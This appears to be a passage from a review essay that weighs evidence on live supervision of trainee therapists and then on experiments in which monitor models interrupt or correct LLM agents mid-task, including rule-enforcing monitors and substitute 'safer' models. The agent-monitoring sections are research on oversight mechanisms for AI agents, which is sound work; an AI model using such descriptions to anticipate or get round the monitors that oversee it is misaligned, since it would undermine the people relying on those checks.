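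Neither method produced most of the benefits a training program would want. The share of counselors who reached proficiency differed between the groups only at the researchers' strictest threshold. Smith and colleagues suggest longer supervision that combines live coaching with recordings. Their earlier pilot study, *Providing Live Supervision Via Teleconferencing Improves Acquisition of Motivational Interviewing Skills* (2007), also followed counselors for three months and found improvement, some of it not statistically significant. It had no control group, so ordinary practice might explain the gains.

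The value of immediate advice may depend on who receives it. Carpenter, Cheng and colleagues (2012), in *"Old dogs" and new skills*, studied 58 addiction clinicians under the same three training conditions. Live supervision worked best for those without a graduate degree who had a strong vocabulary, while recordings worked better for those with a graduate degree. Perhaps experienced people gain more from time to reflect, and an interruption disturbs habits that already work. But the conditions averaged only about 19 people each, and dividing those by education leaves very small groups. The clinicians' skill before training predicted their later performance more reliably than any of these characteristics.

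Some accounts of these trials are more favorable than the results. *Topics and techniques in clinical supervision in psychotherapy training* cites Smith, Weck and a 2016 trial by Carmel and colleagues as evidence that live supervision is superior to approaches less focused on the session itself. *Empirical research in clinical supervision* (Kühne, Maas and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the Smith trial as showing that live supervision beat recordings, which beat no supervision. The individual measures in the Smith trial do not support such a clean ranking, and the advantage in the Weck trial disappeared after adjustment.

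Carmel's trial used bug-in-the-eye in dialectical behavior therapy, a treatment for people who have severe difficulty managing their emotions. It was a feasibility trial, which is mainly meant to test whether a larger trial is practical. Schreyer and colleagues describe the effect of bug-in-the-eye on competence in this trial, compared with usual supervision, as only marginally significant. Kühne and colleagues also list a study of a single trainee in the same therapy, who switched from usual supervision to bug-in-the-eye and back. The trainee felt more confident with the live messages, but one person's experience is weak evidence about trainees in general.

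### Effects on clients

The evidence that supervision benefits clients is weaker than the evidence that it improves therapists' ratings. In the meta-analysis by Schreyer and colleagues, supervision of all kinds reduced patients' symptoms by 0.24 standard deviations, with an interval from zero to 0.48. The reduction was 0.28 compared with no supervision and 0.11 compared with another form of supervision. None of these results was statistically significant. O'Leary (2021) reviewed 12 studies and likewise found little evidence that supervision contributes substantially to clients' welfare.

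Weck and colleagues found no difference in patient outcomes between live and delayed supervision. Their trial had 19 patients in one group and 23 in the other, so a difference would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations or more for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is nearly four times the average effect of supervision on symptoms in the meta-analysis. The trial makes a very large benefit or harm from live messages unlikely, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

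Small effects on clients are not surprising, because the supervisor's advice has to change what the therapist does, and that change has to matter to the client. Schreyer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Webb, DeRubeis and Barber that found no relationship between patient outcomes and either a therapist's competence or adherence to the treatment method, though a smaller analysis found a modest link with competence. If the link is that weak, even a large rise in rated skill could leave symptoms almost unchanged.

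A trial's design can also hide a benefit. In a 2023 study, Andersson and colleagues randomized patients instead of therapists, so the same therapist could receive supervision for one patient and not for another. What the therapist learned from the supervised case could then help the unsupervised one. Closer observation also has a drawback. When Monson and colleagues added session recordings to expert consultation, the effect on patients compared with no consultation was close to zero. The researchers suggest that listening to the recordings took time away from discussing the cases.

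Two trials in the review by Kühne and colleagues tested something closer to an automatic monitor. In a 2017 trial by Davidson and colleagues, one group's therapists and supervisors both received patients' progress scores, with an alert when a patient was getting worse. In the other group, only the therapists received the scores, without alerts. Patients in the group without alerts were less distressed at the end of treatment and at follow-up.

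This does not mean that the alerts did harm, because the patients without them had more therapy sessions, many patients and therapists dropped out, and the groups had only 16 and 25 patients. In a 2014 trial by Grossl and colleagues with 138 patients, sending progress scores to both therapist and supervisor made no significant difference to outcomes, though the trainees were more satisfied with their supervision. A warning that a case is going badly may be of little use unless someone knows how to respond.

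### Students, actors and small samples

Studies with students can show that advice helps beginners carry out a task, but not how experienced therapists would respond to the same messages. Beginners have more to gain from almost any instruction, and practice alone often improves their work. They may also be more willing to follow a supervisor than experienced therapists would be.

Actors make the comparison fairer because every student faces the same patient. But an actor has no illness that can improve, and the sessions end too soon to show whether several weeks of interruptions would make a real client trust the therapist less or stop coming. Testing that requires long treatments with real patients. The trial by Weck and colleagues is the clearest example among those that compare live with delayed supervision.

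Small differences in skill are hard to detect even in a fair comparison, because the ratings are uncertain. In the study by Eisert and colleagues, two trained raters initially agreed so poorly that the researchers had them agree on scores for 24 videos together. The sessions were online, so the raters could see faces but not posture or the distance between the two people. Such disagreement adds noise, and a trial with 20 people per group has little power to detect small differences despite it.

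Rare emergencies are the hardest to study. If one treatment in 100 required a supervisor to step in to prevent serious harm, a group of 19 patients would have only a 17% chance of including such a case. According to its registration, the Weck trial also excluded people who were suicidal, had a diagnosis of addiction or bipolar disorder, or had acute schizophrenia. This was a reasonable precaution, but it removed many of the patients for whom delaying supervision until after the session could be most dangerous.

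## What therapists, clients and supervisors report from live sessions

The trials compare ratings and symptoms, but provide little evidence about why a supervisor stepped in at a given moment or how the people in the room reacted. That evidence comes from surveys, interviews, records of individual sessions and supervisors' own rules. Much of it is from people who teach or promote the method.

### When supervisors step in

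Family therapy had written rules for interrupting trainees by the 1970s. Doty (1985), in *Family Therapy Supervision*, summarizes two early sets, including Montalvo's from 1973. Montalvo wanted the supervisor and trainee to agree beforehand how help would arrive. The supervisor could call the trainee out of the session, or the trainee could step out when in difficulty. They also had to agree which messages were suggestions the trainee could turn down and which were directives the trainee had to follow. Interrupting too often would keep the trainee from becoming competent and independent.

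Haley's 1976 rules are stricter about timing. The supervisor should interrupt only when it is absolutely essential, keep the interruption brief and give only simple instructions. If the instructions become complicated, the trainee leaves the room to discuss them. Larger questions about training wait until before or after the session. The family knows that someone is watching. The trainee decides whether to take a suggestion, which is hard to reconcile with Montalvo's directives and with Haley's own view that the supervisor is responsible for making sure the trainee's therapy works.

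Haley's later practice does not seem to have met the demanding test of "absolutely essential". Haley supervised seven of the eight sessions in the experiment with text on a screen, and messages arrived at a rate of 6 to 17 an hour. One told the therapist to compliment a couple on their progress, which was good advice but not urgent. Haley probably applied a looser standard because a phone call stops the conversation, while a line of text takes only a glance. A limit that makes sense for phone calls may therefore be too strict for text.

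Supervisors at the University of Potsdam sent prompts at least as freely. In *Was lernen Studierende in Rollenspielen mit Simulationspatient*innen*, a study of what students learn from role-plays, Räuchle, Zacharias and colleagues (2023) counted an average of 15.6 prompts per student (SD = 5.1). Praise made up 42% of them and corrections 58%. Most of the corrections concerned how to conduct the conversation or which technique to use, and only 5% concerned the relationship with the patient. The psychology students were practicing on simulated patients, so the supervisors could interrupt purely to teach, without putting anyone's treatment at risk.

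Moorehouse and Carr (1999), in *The correlates of phone-in frequency, duration and the number of suggestions made*, found that clients cooperated more in sessions with real families when the supervisor phoned the therapist five or fewer times. The length of a call made no significant difference. Clients also tended to cooperate more after calls with four or more suggestions, which gives little support to Haley's rule about simple instructions. These findings don't prove that calling less makes clients cooperate, because supervisors probably phone more when a session is already going badly. Therapists in the sessions with few calls were less collaborative with their clients, which surprised the researchers.

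More recent guidance leaves the supervisor to judge when to intervene. The Victorian Government's *Live supervision*, an Australian guideline, describes a supervisor who intervenes "only when helpful", and warns that live supervision done less well can disempower the trainee. Boise State University's *Live Supervisor Handbook* (2024) has supervisors watch counseling students on a monitor, type feedback on their strengths and weaknesses, and hold brief consultations before or after the session. "Helpful" is a weaker test than "essential", but neither is specific enough to help a supervisor recognize when to intervene.

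In Böhm and colleagues' Austrian program, trainees practice on one another, working on their real problems in front of about eight other students and two trainers. The trainers can step in when a session is stuck or a serious mistake is about to harm the person in the client's role. Stepping in can reassure a student or badly unsettle one, so Böhm and colleagues advise agreeing with the group beforehand on when help is needed and discussing afterwards how the student experienced it. Such an agreement makes an interruption less of a shock, but it is less useful when the trainee has no idea that anything is wrong.

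Some corrections need more explanation than a short message can hold. *Videoconference for Psychotherapy Training and Supervision* includes a transcript of a group reviewing a recorded session, in which the supervisor told a therapist that he was challenging his client too early. The therapist disagreed because his own tone seemed soothing to him. The supervisor pointed out that his words usually trailed off gently but ended sharply here. After more discussion, the therapist could hear the difference, and they switched to another recording to compare. If the supervisor had typed "you sound harsh" during the session, the therapist would have received the conclusion without the evidence.

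### Dependence on the supervisor

A harsher version of Montalvo's worry about frequent interruptions is that the supervisor ends up using the trainee as an instrument to treat the client. Scherl and Haley acknowledge this danger with the earpiece, saying it could make a session resemble someone giving a robot instructions.

Something close to this happened in Scherl and Haley's own screen experiment. A therapist was partway through a sentence about how the client might one day become a grandmother. The supervisor used the screen to ask whether the client knew a grandmother she admired, and the therapist finished the sentence by putting that question to the client. Scherl and Haley praise how smoothly this moved the client from her quarrels with her daughter to a goal she might work toward. The therapist spoke skillfully but had almost no time to consider whether the question was a good one.

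Trainees can rely on a supervisor's authority even without a screen or earpiece. Böhm and colleagues have seen students who are looking for security treat their trainers' remarks as truths or turn them into simple rules that ignore the context. Their remedy is to have the student assess the session before anyone else comments, and then to collect opinions from the whole group. They hope students will develop an "inner supervisor."

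Who supervises may also affect dependence. *Two Models of Live Supervision* (Roberts, 2025) compares a single supervisor who guides the session with a team of trainees who supervise one another from behind the mirror. The team arrangement gave trainees more responsibility for their own learning. According to Doty, an earlier study by Roberts found both arrangements effective for teaching skills, so sharing authority need not make training less effective.

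Defenders of live prompts reply that the therapist remains in charge. Scherl and Haley see short messages mainly as reminders of things the trainee has learned but forgotten in the moment. Their six trainees said the screen gave them more autonomy, though they were comparing it with phone calls and knocks on the door, not with working alone. Each trainee already had between 150 and 300 hours of experience with clients.

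The freedom to reject a prompt is most useful to a therapist who has another plan. A beginner with no plan can reword the supervisor's idea and still depend on it completely. Partly for this reason, *Videoconference for Psychotherapy Training and Supervision* recommends its remote method only for licensed therapists. A beginner might raise a difficult subject on the supervisor's advice, handle it badly, and be unable to repair the damage once the supervisor has gone.

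### Divided attention and anxiety

A therapist who receives prompts has to follow two people at once. Scherl and Haley's trainees had trouble watching both the client and the light on the phone, and they disliked knocks on the door even more. Text on a screen reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The review *Empirical research in clinical supervision* describes a 2013 survey by Jakob and colleagues in which patients, therapists and supervisors all found bug-in-the-eye helpful, but split attention was a drawback. In interviews published in 2015, therapists also mentioned early anxiety and the work of organizing the sessions. The two studies covered subgroups of only ten and eight people.

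The form of the message matters. One system that Scherl and Haley describe showed therapists 14 icons, one for each type of response they might give, and critics suspected this was too much to take in while listening to a client. Another showed only a line that rose when the therapist was doing well and fell when they were not. A line takes less effort to read than a sentence, but the therapist has to work out what to change.

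Bistline, in *The impact of live supervision on the family therapist's level of immediacy*, looked for visible signs of strain. Three supervisors each phoned two therapists at least three times. Judges rated the therapists' anxiety, responsiveness and genuineness in the two minutes before and after each call, and the ratings did not differ significantly. Six therapists are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Comparing the minutes around a call also misses any anxiety from being observed for the whole hour.

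The graduates interviewed by Böhm and colleagues remembered that kind of anxiety. They had worried about what their trainers and fellow students would think of them, but they had also felt relieved and safe knowing that one of those people could step in.

When supervision happens after the session rather than during it, trainees who fear judgment can choose what to report. Dowdall's *Influences on Trainee Non-disclosure in Supervision* reviewed eight studies published between 2008 and 2020 and found that trainees withheld things from supervisors whether or not they got on with them. Some feared for their grades or careers, and others wanted to keep a supervisor's good opinion. One trainee was so afraid of a client that they brought their least troublesome case to supervision instead, and another admitted to making things up.

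A supervisor who watches a session live sees the trainee's mistake, but the trainee can still hide having been lost or frightened, and the supervisor behind the mirror is also the person who grades the trainee. Dowdall's eight studies concern supervision in general, so they don't show whether trainees are more candid with a supervisor who has already seen the mistake.

### How clients respond

Most clients researchers have asked did not mind the interruptions. *Empirical research in clinical supervision* describes Locke's 2001 survey of 108 clients whose therapists had live supervision with video and a phone. The clients felt comfortable with it, and those who found it helpful and unintrusive were more satisfied with their therapy. Good interruptions may improve therapy, or people who like their therapist may be more forgiving about the phone. Such a survey also misses anyone who refused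 observed sessions.

In *A study of live supervisory phone-ins in collaborative family therapy*, Moorhouse and Carr (2001) examined the behavior, rather than the opinions, of five supervisors, 19 trainees and 20 clients before, during and after 88 phone calls. Whether the client cooperated after a call was related only to how collaborative the therapist was, and not to any category of supervisor behavior. The supervisor's advice may still have mattered, but it could reach the client only through what the therapist did with it.

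Moorhouse and Carr were surprised to find that clients tended to resist after the quality of the therapist's behavior matched the supervisor's. Perhaps these therapists kept talking the way the supervisor had talked to them on the phone, and stopped responding to the client. Or tense moments may have affected everyone's behavior, including the client's. If the first explanation is right, therapists should do more than relay the supervisor's message.

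Clients may also react to a supervisor they cannot see. *Videoconference for Psychotherapy Training and Supervision* warns that a perfectionistic client may imagine the supervisor silently criticizing them, and suggests that the therapist treat this as material for the therapy. In Scherl and Haley's clinic, the man who could read the therapist's screen repeated several messages to his partner while the therapist was out of the room. Scherl and Haley record distress only in the therapist on this occasion.

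### One session in detail

The second transcript in *Videoconference for Psychotherapy Training and Supervision* shows several of these problems arising together. The client was a 20-year-old woman whose therapy had reduced her anxiety and then stalled. Her therapist, who was already licensed, offered a session with live supervision, and she agreed. The supervisor watched her by webcam and typed prompts to a laptop beside her.

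The client called her harsh inner voice "the policeman" and thought of it as part of herself. The supervisor typed that the policeman was not part of her and only masqueraded as her. The therapist told her nearly the same thing, adding that the policeman wore a mask of her, but she did not understand. He then compared the policeman to a scab, which belongs to the body for a while and disappears as the skin heals. After he passed on the supervisor's image of a vine and a tree, she told him he had just said something profound.

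Later in the session, the therapist repeated several of the supervisor's prompts with only a word or two changed. The article presents this as learning. The therapist used the method successfully on a difficult case and became aware of a tendency to avoid complex feelings, which earlier supervision after the fact had not achieved. A critic could take the repeated prompts as evidence that the supervisor was conducting the session and the therapist was reading out the supervisor's words.

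The transcript doesn't show which of these readings is right, because a therapist who is learning and one who is only obeying would both repeat the prompts. The scab comparison is some evidence of independent thought. A later session without the supervisor, like those Smith and colleagues rated in their trial with counselors, would be a better test.

For years the client had turned her anger at her mother against herself. Toward the end, the supervisor inferred that she had done this to protect her mother and must therefore have positive feelings toward her. The therapist said this was obvious.

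The client replied that she had some positive feelings, but not many. The therapist insisted that they had been strong enough to make her protect her mother. She said she felt mostly pity and added, "I don't think that's positive." He answered that pity alone would not explain what she had done. He then suggested that she hid her positive feelings more than her anger, and she agreed.

The supervisor may have been right. According to the theory behind this form of therapy, people have mixed feelings toward their parents, usually including love, and need to face all of those feelings. But a supervisor who holds this theory expects to find love before the client has said anything. Once the therapist describes the feelings as hidden, the client's denial counts as support for the inference. Her eventual agreement is not strong evidence either, because the therapist had already contradicted her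 twice.

### Who can catch a supervisor's error

The client knew her own feelings best, and she objected. But she was arguing with the therapist, who was defending a conclusion he had not reached himself. The supervisor could see her reaction but left soon afterwards, with a final note that facing complex feelings was important. If the conclusion was wrong, the therapist had to notice and correct it alone.

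A therapist is well placed to question a prompt, because he is in the room while a remote supervisor sees only what the camera shows. Haley's rules let him refuse, which is a useful check, but he can also be wrong. The co-therapist in Scherl and Haley's study who ignored an instruction was working with a tired couple in a session that had stalled. The supervisor wanted the couple to pose as a sculpture of their relationship, and the co-therapist did not want to take part in that sort of exercise. His partner noticed the message, and when the supervisor displayed it again, she carried it out. The session began to progress, and the co-therapist later used the technique himself. If he had been working alone, the exercise would probably not have happened.

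Many trainees would find it hard to refuse a supervisor's prompt. In several studies that Dowdall reviewed, trainees described supervisors who would not discuss any approach except their own, and one trainee said it was difficult to confront an authority. A trainee who hides mistakes to protect a grade has much the same reason to follow a prompt that seems wrong. Dowdall suggests that supervisors talk about their own mistakes, which might make it easier for trainees to admit theirs and to disagree.

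The speed of live supervision makes disagreement harder still. When they reviewed the recorded session, the therapist could say that he had not been challenging the client, and the supervisor then had to explain. They could not have had that conversation on a screen while the client was talking. Scherl and Haley's trainee who could not understand a message about the client's mother had to leave the room to ask about it. The supervisor meant that the mother might mind that the couple were unmarried, but the trainee thought "something sensitive" referred to intimacy. The advice may have been sound, but the seven-word message did not make it clear.

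*Videoconference for Psychotherapy Training and Supervision* argues that live work also exposes the supervisor to scrutiny, because everyone can see at once whether the advice helps. That is true when a suggestion falls flat, but less so when a mistaken suggestion is persuasive and the client goes along with it. Remote supervisors may also lose the connection just after sending a therapist in a new direction, and so miss the result. The article's first author had minor or major connection problems in about a fifth of video calls over more than three years.

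### Relying on self-report and single cases

People's own accounts are good evidence of how live supervision feels. If trainees report that they cannot follow the client and the phone at the same time, an outside rating is unlikely to prove them wrong. The accounts are much weaker evidence of trainees' skill. In Doty's study of 50 family therapy trainees, supervisors consistently rated the trainees lower than the trainees rated themselves, so at least one set of ratings was inaccurate, though it may have been the supervisors who were too harsh.

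Trainees can also fail to notice what they have gained. About 85% of the opinions that Räuchle and colleagues collected favored using live supervision in psychotherapy degrees. Yet students who had received prompts named much the same lessons as students who had only done the role-play. Ten of the 18 supervised students interviewed mentioned extra points, such as summarizing what a patient had said, but none of the ten had received more than three prompts about them. The researchers concluded that live supervision added nothing specific to what students felt they had learned about basic skills. But in the experiment by Maaß and colleagues, observers saw a large improvement that the students did not see in themselves.

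Who is interviewed can also affect the findings. Böhm and colleagues, all three of them trainers in the method, interviewed six graduates, two for each author. They deliberately included people who had struggled with working in front of the group, which makes the sample less favorable to the method than it might have been. All six said they were glad to have done it. But they had all finished the program and become therapists, so the sample excluded anyone who had left because of the group.

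One transcript shows that a therapist can press a supervisor's inference on a client who has rejected it, but we can't tell from it how often this happens or how the session would have gone if the supervisor had typed nothing. The client said at the end that she was very satisfied with the session, though she had no unsupervised version to compare it with.

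## Experiments in which a monitor corrects a model during a task

Vasudev and colleagues tested three models on three sets of tasks, with and without a monitor. On two of the sets, no model did better with the monitor than alone, and one model did far worse. Other groups have since reported large gains from monitors that interrupt more selectively and give more specific advice.

### A monitor that predicts failure well

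The monitor, which the paper calls a critic, was a version of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. The researchers trained it on steps from agents' attempts at 158 tasks from HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and GAIA, a harder set that requires web searches and other tools. They labeled each attempt only by how it ended, so the monitor learned to predict the result but not to find the step that caused it. Even a sensible first step counted as a sign of failure if the attempt later failed.

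On 21 tasks that were not in its training data, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of rating a randomly chosen example from a failing run as riskier than one from a successful run. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Because AUROC measures only the ranking, a monitor can score well and still raise too many alarms if its threshold is too low.

The monitor interrupted when it estimated the probability of failure at above 60%, up to three times per task. The acting model could take at most 15 actions. The researchers tested ROLLBACK, which undoes the latest action, and APPEND, which adds a warning that asks the model to reconsider but names no specific mistake. They ran each method with the monitor's raw estimates and with estimates adjusted for overconfidence.

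The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed, using whichever set of estimates gave the better result.

| Tasks | Acting model | Alone | Undoing a step | Adding a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 51.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 36.7 |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 27.8 | 31.1 |
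| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

On HotPotQA, MiniMax's best result was a fall from 64% to 38.5%, and GLM's was no change. The 38.5% seems to average only two of MiniMax's three runs; the average of all three is 38.0%. On GAIA, every model did worse under every version. But with only 30 tasks, the researchers could reliably detect only changes of about 12 points or more, so MiniMax's 30-point loss is much stronger evidence than the smaller losses. The paper lists GLM's smallest loss on GAIA as 4.4 points, but the success rates it reports give 3.3.

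The largest gain on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, was Qwen's 2.8 points. Its *p*-value was 0.014, but the researchers tried four versions of the monitor, and a standard correction for multiple tests would raise it to about 0.056. They treat the gain as evidence that the monitor helps, but not of how much. They also report that no version did harm on ALFWorld, although some scores fell by up to 1.3 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

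Undoing a step did better than a warning in seven of the nine rows, mostly by a few points. A warning leaves the doubtful action in the model's context and adds a note that it may be wrong, whereas undoing removes the action. MiniMax did badly with both methods, and the choice between them made little difference.

### Interrupting answers that were already right

Nearly all the harm occurred on tasks that the acting model would have completed alone in one or two steps. One HotPotQA question asked for a Cantonese slang term that can mean "ghost man" and also refers to Westerners. Qwen immediately gave the correct answer, "gweilo". After three interruptions, it answered in Chinese characters instead of the English spelling and failed. On another question, it changed the correct year, 1974, to 2004.

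A third question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2*. Qwen had the right answer at once, but the monitor interrupted and Qwen began a search. The search triggered another interruption, and the cycle repeated until Qwen ran out of steps without submitting an answer. MiniMax often failed this way, and the share of HotPotQA questions it left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. A larger step budget might have prevented some of these failures, so the size of MiniMax's loss depends partly on the step limit.

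Interruptions sometimes helped in the same way. When asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, Qwen first guessed Carter, but the interruptions made it look up the answer, which was Seals. In that run of 100 questions, the monitor disrupted 11 tasks and recovered 7. Although it had an AUROC of 0.94, it interrupted at least three times on 78 questions. Qwen alone had answered 58 of the 100 correctly, so the monitor must have needlessly interrupted on at least 36 questions that Qwen could answer without help.

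Vasudev and colleagues recommend allowing no interruptions in the first two steps, which they estimate regains two to three points on the easier tasks. But when they allowed only late interruptions on ALFWorld, Qwen's success rate with undoing fell from 7.9% to 4.3%, below its 5.8% without a monitor, and the gain with warnings disappeared. Early interruptions seem to do harm when the model's first move is usually right and to help when it is usually wrong.

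### Changing the monitor and its messages

Adjusting the threshold did not solve the problem. Across thresholds from 40% to 90%, Qwen's best score on HotPotQA was 54%, three points below its score without the monitor. Qwen scored 51% with the monitor at its normal threshold, 49% with random interruptions at the monitor's usual rate, and 53% with a simple rule that allowed interruptions only after step 5. The normal threshold had given 54.7% in the main experiment, so differences of a few points mean little.

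A monitor with 14 billion parameters, about 23 times as many as the small one, predicted failure slightly less well. Its AUROC was 0.905 with the same training settings and 0.927 with the best settings. Vasudev and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained only about 4,000 examples from two sets of tasks. They did not use the larger monitor to interrupt live tasks, so we can infer little from the result about a capable modern model that could also explain what had gone wrong.

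The effect of the wording depended on the acting model. When the monitor triggered APPEND without showing a message, Qwen's score rose from 49.7% to 52.0%, but GLM's fell from 71.0% to 68.7%. When the researchers replaced the standard warning with a longer one written by the acting model itself, Qwen's score rose to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. This is a weak test of whether better advice helps, because the message template had no place for a diagnosis. It began with "STOP", gave the predicted chance of failure and asked for a different approach, so a model with a correct answer would have had to abandon that answer to comply.

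### Choosing among finished attempts

Vasudev and colleagues also estimated how much a perfect monitor could improve results on HotPotQA if it interrupted only runs that were going to fail. The estimated gain was 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. The paper gives this ceiling as 4 to 8 points in one place, 3 to 8 in another and 1 to 3 in its conclusion. Only the 4 to 8 range matches its tables. The 1 to 3 range is closer to the gains the researchers measured on ALFWorld.

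They then considered letting the model finish two attempts and having a perfect judge pick the better one. In the paper's tables, this gains 11.0 points for Qwen, 6.7 for GLM and 11.0 for MiniMax. The text gives a range of 11 to 17, which the tables again do not support. The paper calls the advantage of choosing over interrupting a "disruption tax" and puts it at 6 to 11 points, but the tables give 3.3, 2.0 and 7.0.

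The name is misleading too, because a monitor that interrupts only failing runs has no successes to disrupt. Choosing between two attempts works better than interrupting one because a second attempt rescues more failures. Interruption rescued 11% to 18% of failed tasks and a second attempt rescued 23% to 31%, calculated by dividing each gain by the model's failure rate. A fresh attempt does not have to continue from the text of a failing one. The judge can also examine the finished answer, while a monitor sees only the text written so far.

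These figures assume a judge that never makes a mistake. Vasudev and colleagues used the monitor's scores to choose between two attempts, one successful and one failed. This method picked the successful attempt in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen, no better than chance. Choosing works better where there is a reliable check, such as a test that a program must pass.

Even a perfect judge could pick a right answer from Qwen's two attempts on only 68% of the questions. The figure would be 82% if the attempts succeeded or failed independently, but Qwen tends to fail the same questions twice. Two attempts also use about twice as much computing as one. And the method requires attempts that leave no lasting effects, so an agent could use it to draft a report but not to make a bank transfer.

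Differences between unaided attempts also affect how to read *r* and *d*. The figures for Qwen imply that a second run without a monitor would fail between 4 and 11 of the 100 questions that the first run got right, and solve about as many that the first run failed. Some of the 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries in the monitored run were therefore probably due to chance. Chance adds about equally to both counts, so the change in the overall success rate is more reliable than either count.

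### AgentTether

Zhao and colleagues tested AgentTether on tasks that the acting model had already failed. They gave Qwen3.7-max, a much stronger model than Qwen-3-8B, 261 customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and banking. It failed 123 and got up to three more attempts at each. The experiment left out the tasks that succeeded the first time, so the monitor had no chance to disrupt them.

After a failed attempt, AgentTether links the steps that depend on one another and looks for unusual parts of the run. A separate model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, uses this evidence to identify the cause of the failure, and the next attempt begins with that model's guidance. In one banking task, the agent had to deposit a $25 check before closing an account. It left the amount out of the deposit command, so the deposit failed and it could not close the account. The agent kept repeating the command, and when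 it reflected on the failure, it attributed the problem to the account information. Useful guidance would tell it to include the amount.

During the new attempt, the monitor looks for repeated commands, drift from the goal, unexpected destructive actions and corrections the agent has not yet made. It interrupts only if it has specific evidence tied to the guidance, and it leaves some time between interruptions. It picks the least disruptive response available, usually a note attached to a tool's result. It stops interrupting once the agent has made all the expected corrections.

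Retrying alone repaired 43% of the failed tasks. Guidance at the start of each attempt raised this to 60%, and adding interruptions raised it to 69%. The best estimate is therefore that interruptions account for 9 points of the 26-point gain over retrying alone.

Interruptions fixed 16 tasks that had failed with guidance alone and broke 5 that had succeeded. That makes *r* about 33% and *d* about 7%, so the break-even failure rate is about 17%. With guidance alone, 40% of the tasks failed, well above the break-even rate. Most of the benefit was in banking, where interruptions helped 13 tasks and hurt 3. In air travel, they helped 2 and hurt 2.

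The three banking tasks that went wrong averaged 29.3 interruptions, compared with 11.3 for the 13 that improved. Zhao and colleagues found that repeated warnings around a necessary action could make the agent revise its plan instead of carrying out the action. Three cases are very few, and a run that is going badly will also set off more warnings.

### Reminders, substitutes and rules

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) built a monitor for rules about the order of events, such as delivering one package before another. Its rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or next. A language model identifies the events in each step, and a program then works out what each rule still requires. For example, if a rule requires picking something up and later putting it down, only putting it down is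 still required after the pickup.

A program does this bookkeeping because language models are unreliable at it. When Alamdari and colleagues asked models whether one event had followed another, the smaller models began to make mistakes once the events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models tested handled this simple rule, but their accuracy also fell over long gaps when the rule was complicated.

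The monitor samples possible continuations of the run and estimates the chance that the agent will break a rule within three steps. If the risk is too high, the monitor can add a reminder of the specific rule, draw five possible actions and choose the one with the fewest predicted violations, or take the next action from a "safer model". The "safer model" is the same model with different instructions, which include the rules and the past actions but not the task.

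The researchers compared these responses in a delivery puzzle, a cooking game and a simulated science laboratory, with 40 runs of each method in each setting. For every acting model in every setting, at least one response reduced violations, and task scores did not drop significantly. No single response was best for every model and setting. Chance alone will often make at least one of three responses look better than no response, so this standard is easy to meet.

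The agent's instructions already repeated the rules at every step, so the reminder only drew attention to the rule most at risk of being broken. Substitution doesn't depend on the agent heeding a reminder, but a substitute model that hasn't been given the task may choose an action that is allowed but useless. Taking only the next action from the substitute limits this problem. The researchers chose agents weak enough to break rules fairly often, so correction would help less with a model that rarely breaks them.

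In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, a system called Agent-C checks an action against such rules while the model is still writing it. If the action would break a rule, Agent-C goes back and generates one that complies. Like Claude Code's check on commands, this method works even for irreversible actions. However, the rule must be precise enough to check, so the method can't be applied to a judgment like "this run will probably fail".

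### Why the results disagree

Task difficulty explains some of the disagreement, as the break-even formula would predict. Vasudev and colleagues found gains only on their hardest tasks, and AgentTether worked only on tasks that had already failed. But Qwen-3-8B failed 81% of the GAIA tasks on its own and still did worse with the monitor.

A newer paper, *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026), compares five monitoring systems on the same tasks and with the same acting model, the small Qwen3.5-9B. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the model alone had an average score of 0.170. Two of the systems left this almost unchanged, two raised it to about 0.26, and Sentry, the researchers' own system, raised it to 0.468. Three of the four other systems also scored below the model alone on at least one of the four sets of tasks. Since the tasks were equally difficult for all five systems, these differences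 must come from the monitors.

Sentry asks the agent to correct commands that the environment cannot accept. When the agent is stuck in a loop or its reasoning is unsupported, Sentry diagnoses the problem and gives advice based on up to five lessons retrieved from similar failures it repaired earlier. To test this advice, Ji and colleagues copied 200 runs at the point where Sentry was about to give it, then continued each run both with and without the advice. The agent recovered from the immediate problem in 60.5% of the runs with advice and 33.5% of those without. The final score was better with advice in 74 pairs, worse in 25 and tied in 101.

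Two tests of Sentry suggest that the timing and content of an intervention both matter. When Sentry intervened without first checking whether help was needed, the WebShop score fell to 0.136, below that of the model alone. When it retrieved lessons at random, performance was about 29% lower than with lessons matched to the failure. A poorly matched message can also do harm. A rival system's warning about an unchanged page helped an agent stuck in a search loop. On another task, the same warning appeared after the agent had correctly selected product options, and the agent left the page and bought the item without them.

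AgentTether's results also suggest that the diagnosis matters. Telling the acting model only how its last attempt had failed the evaluation repaired 39% of tasks, slightly fewer than blind retries. When Zhao and colleagues removed the component that had learned what normal runs look like, the system still interrupted, but its repair rate fell from 69% to 46%, only three points above blind retries. The generic warning that Vasudev and colleagues used gave the acting model even less information.

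But more advice can make an agent perform worse. The AgentTether study found that agents soon drift away from guidance given once at the start. Yet when Ji and colleagues kept all of Sentry's lessons permanently in the agent's context, the WebShop score fell from 0.364 to 0.296. An agent with every lesson in its context must keep deciding which ones apply, and it often gets this wrong. Advice seems to work best when it is given at the time of the failure it is meant to fix.

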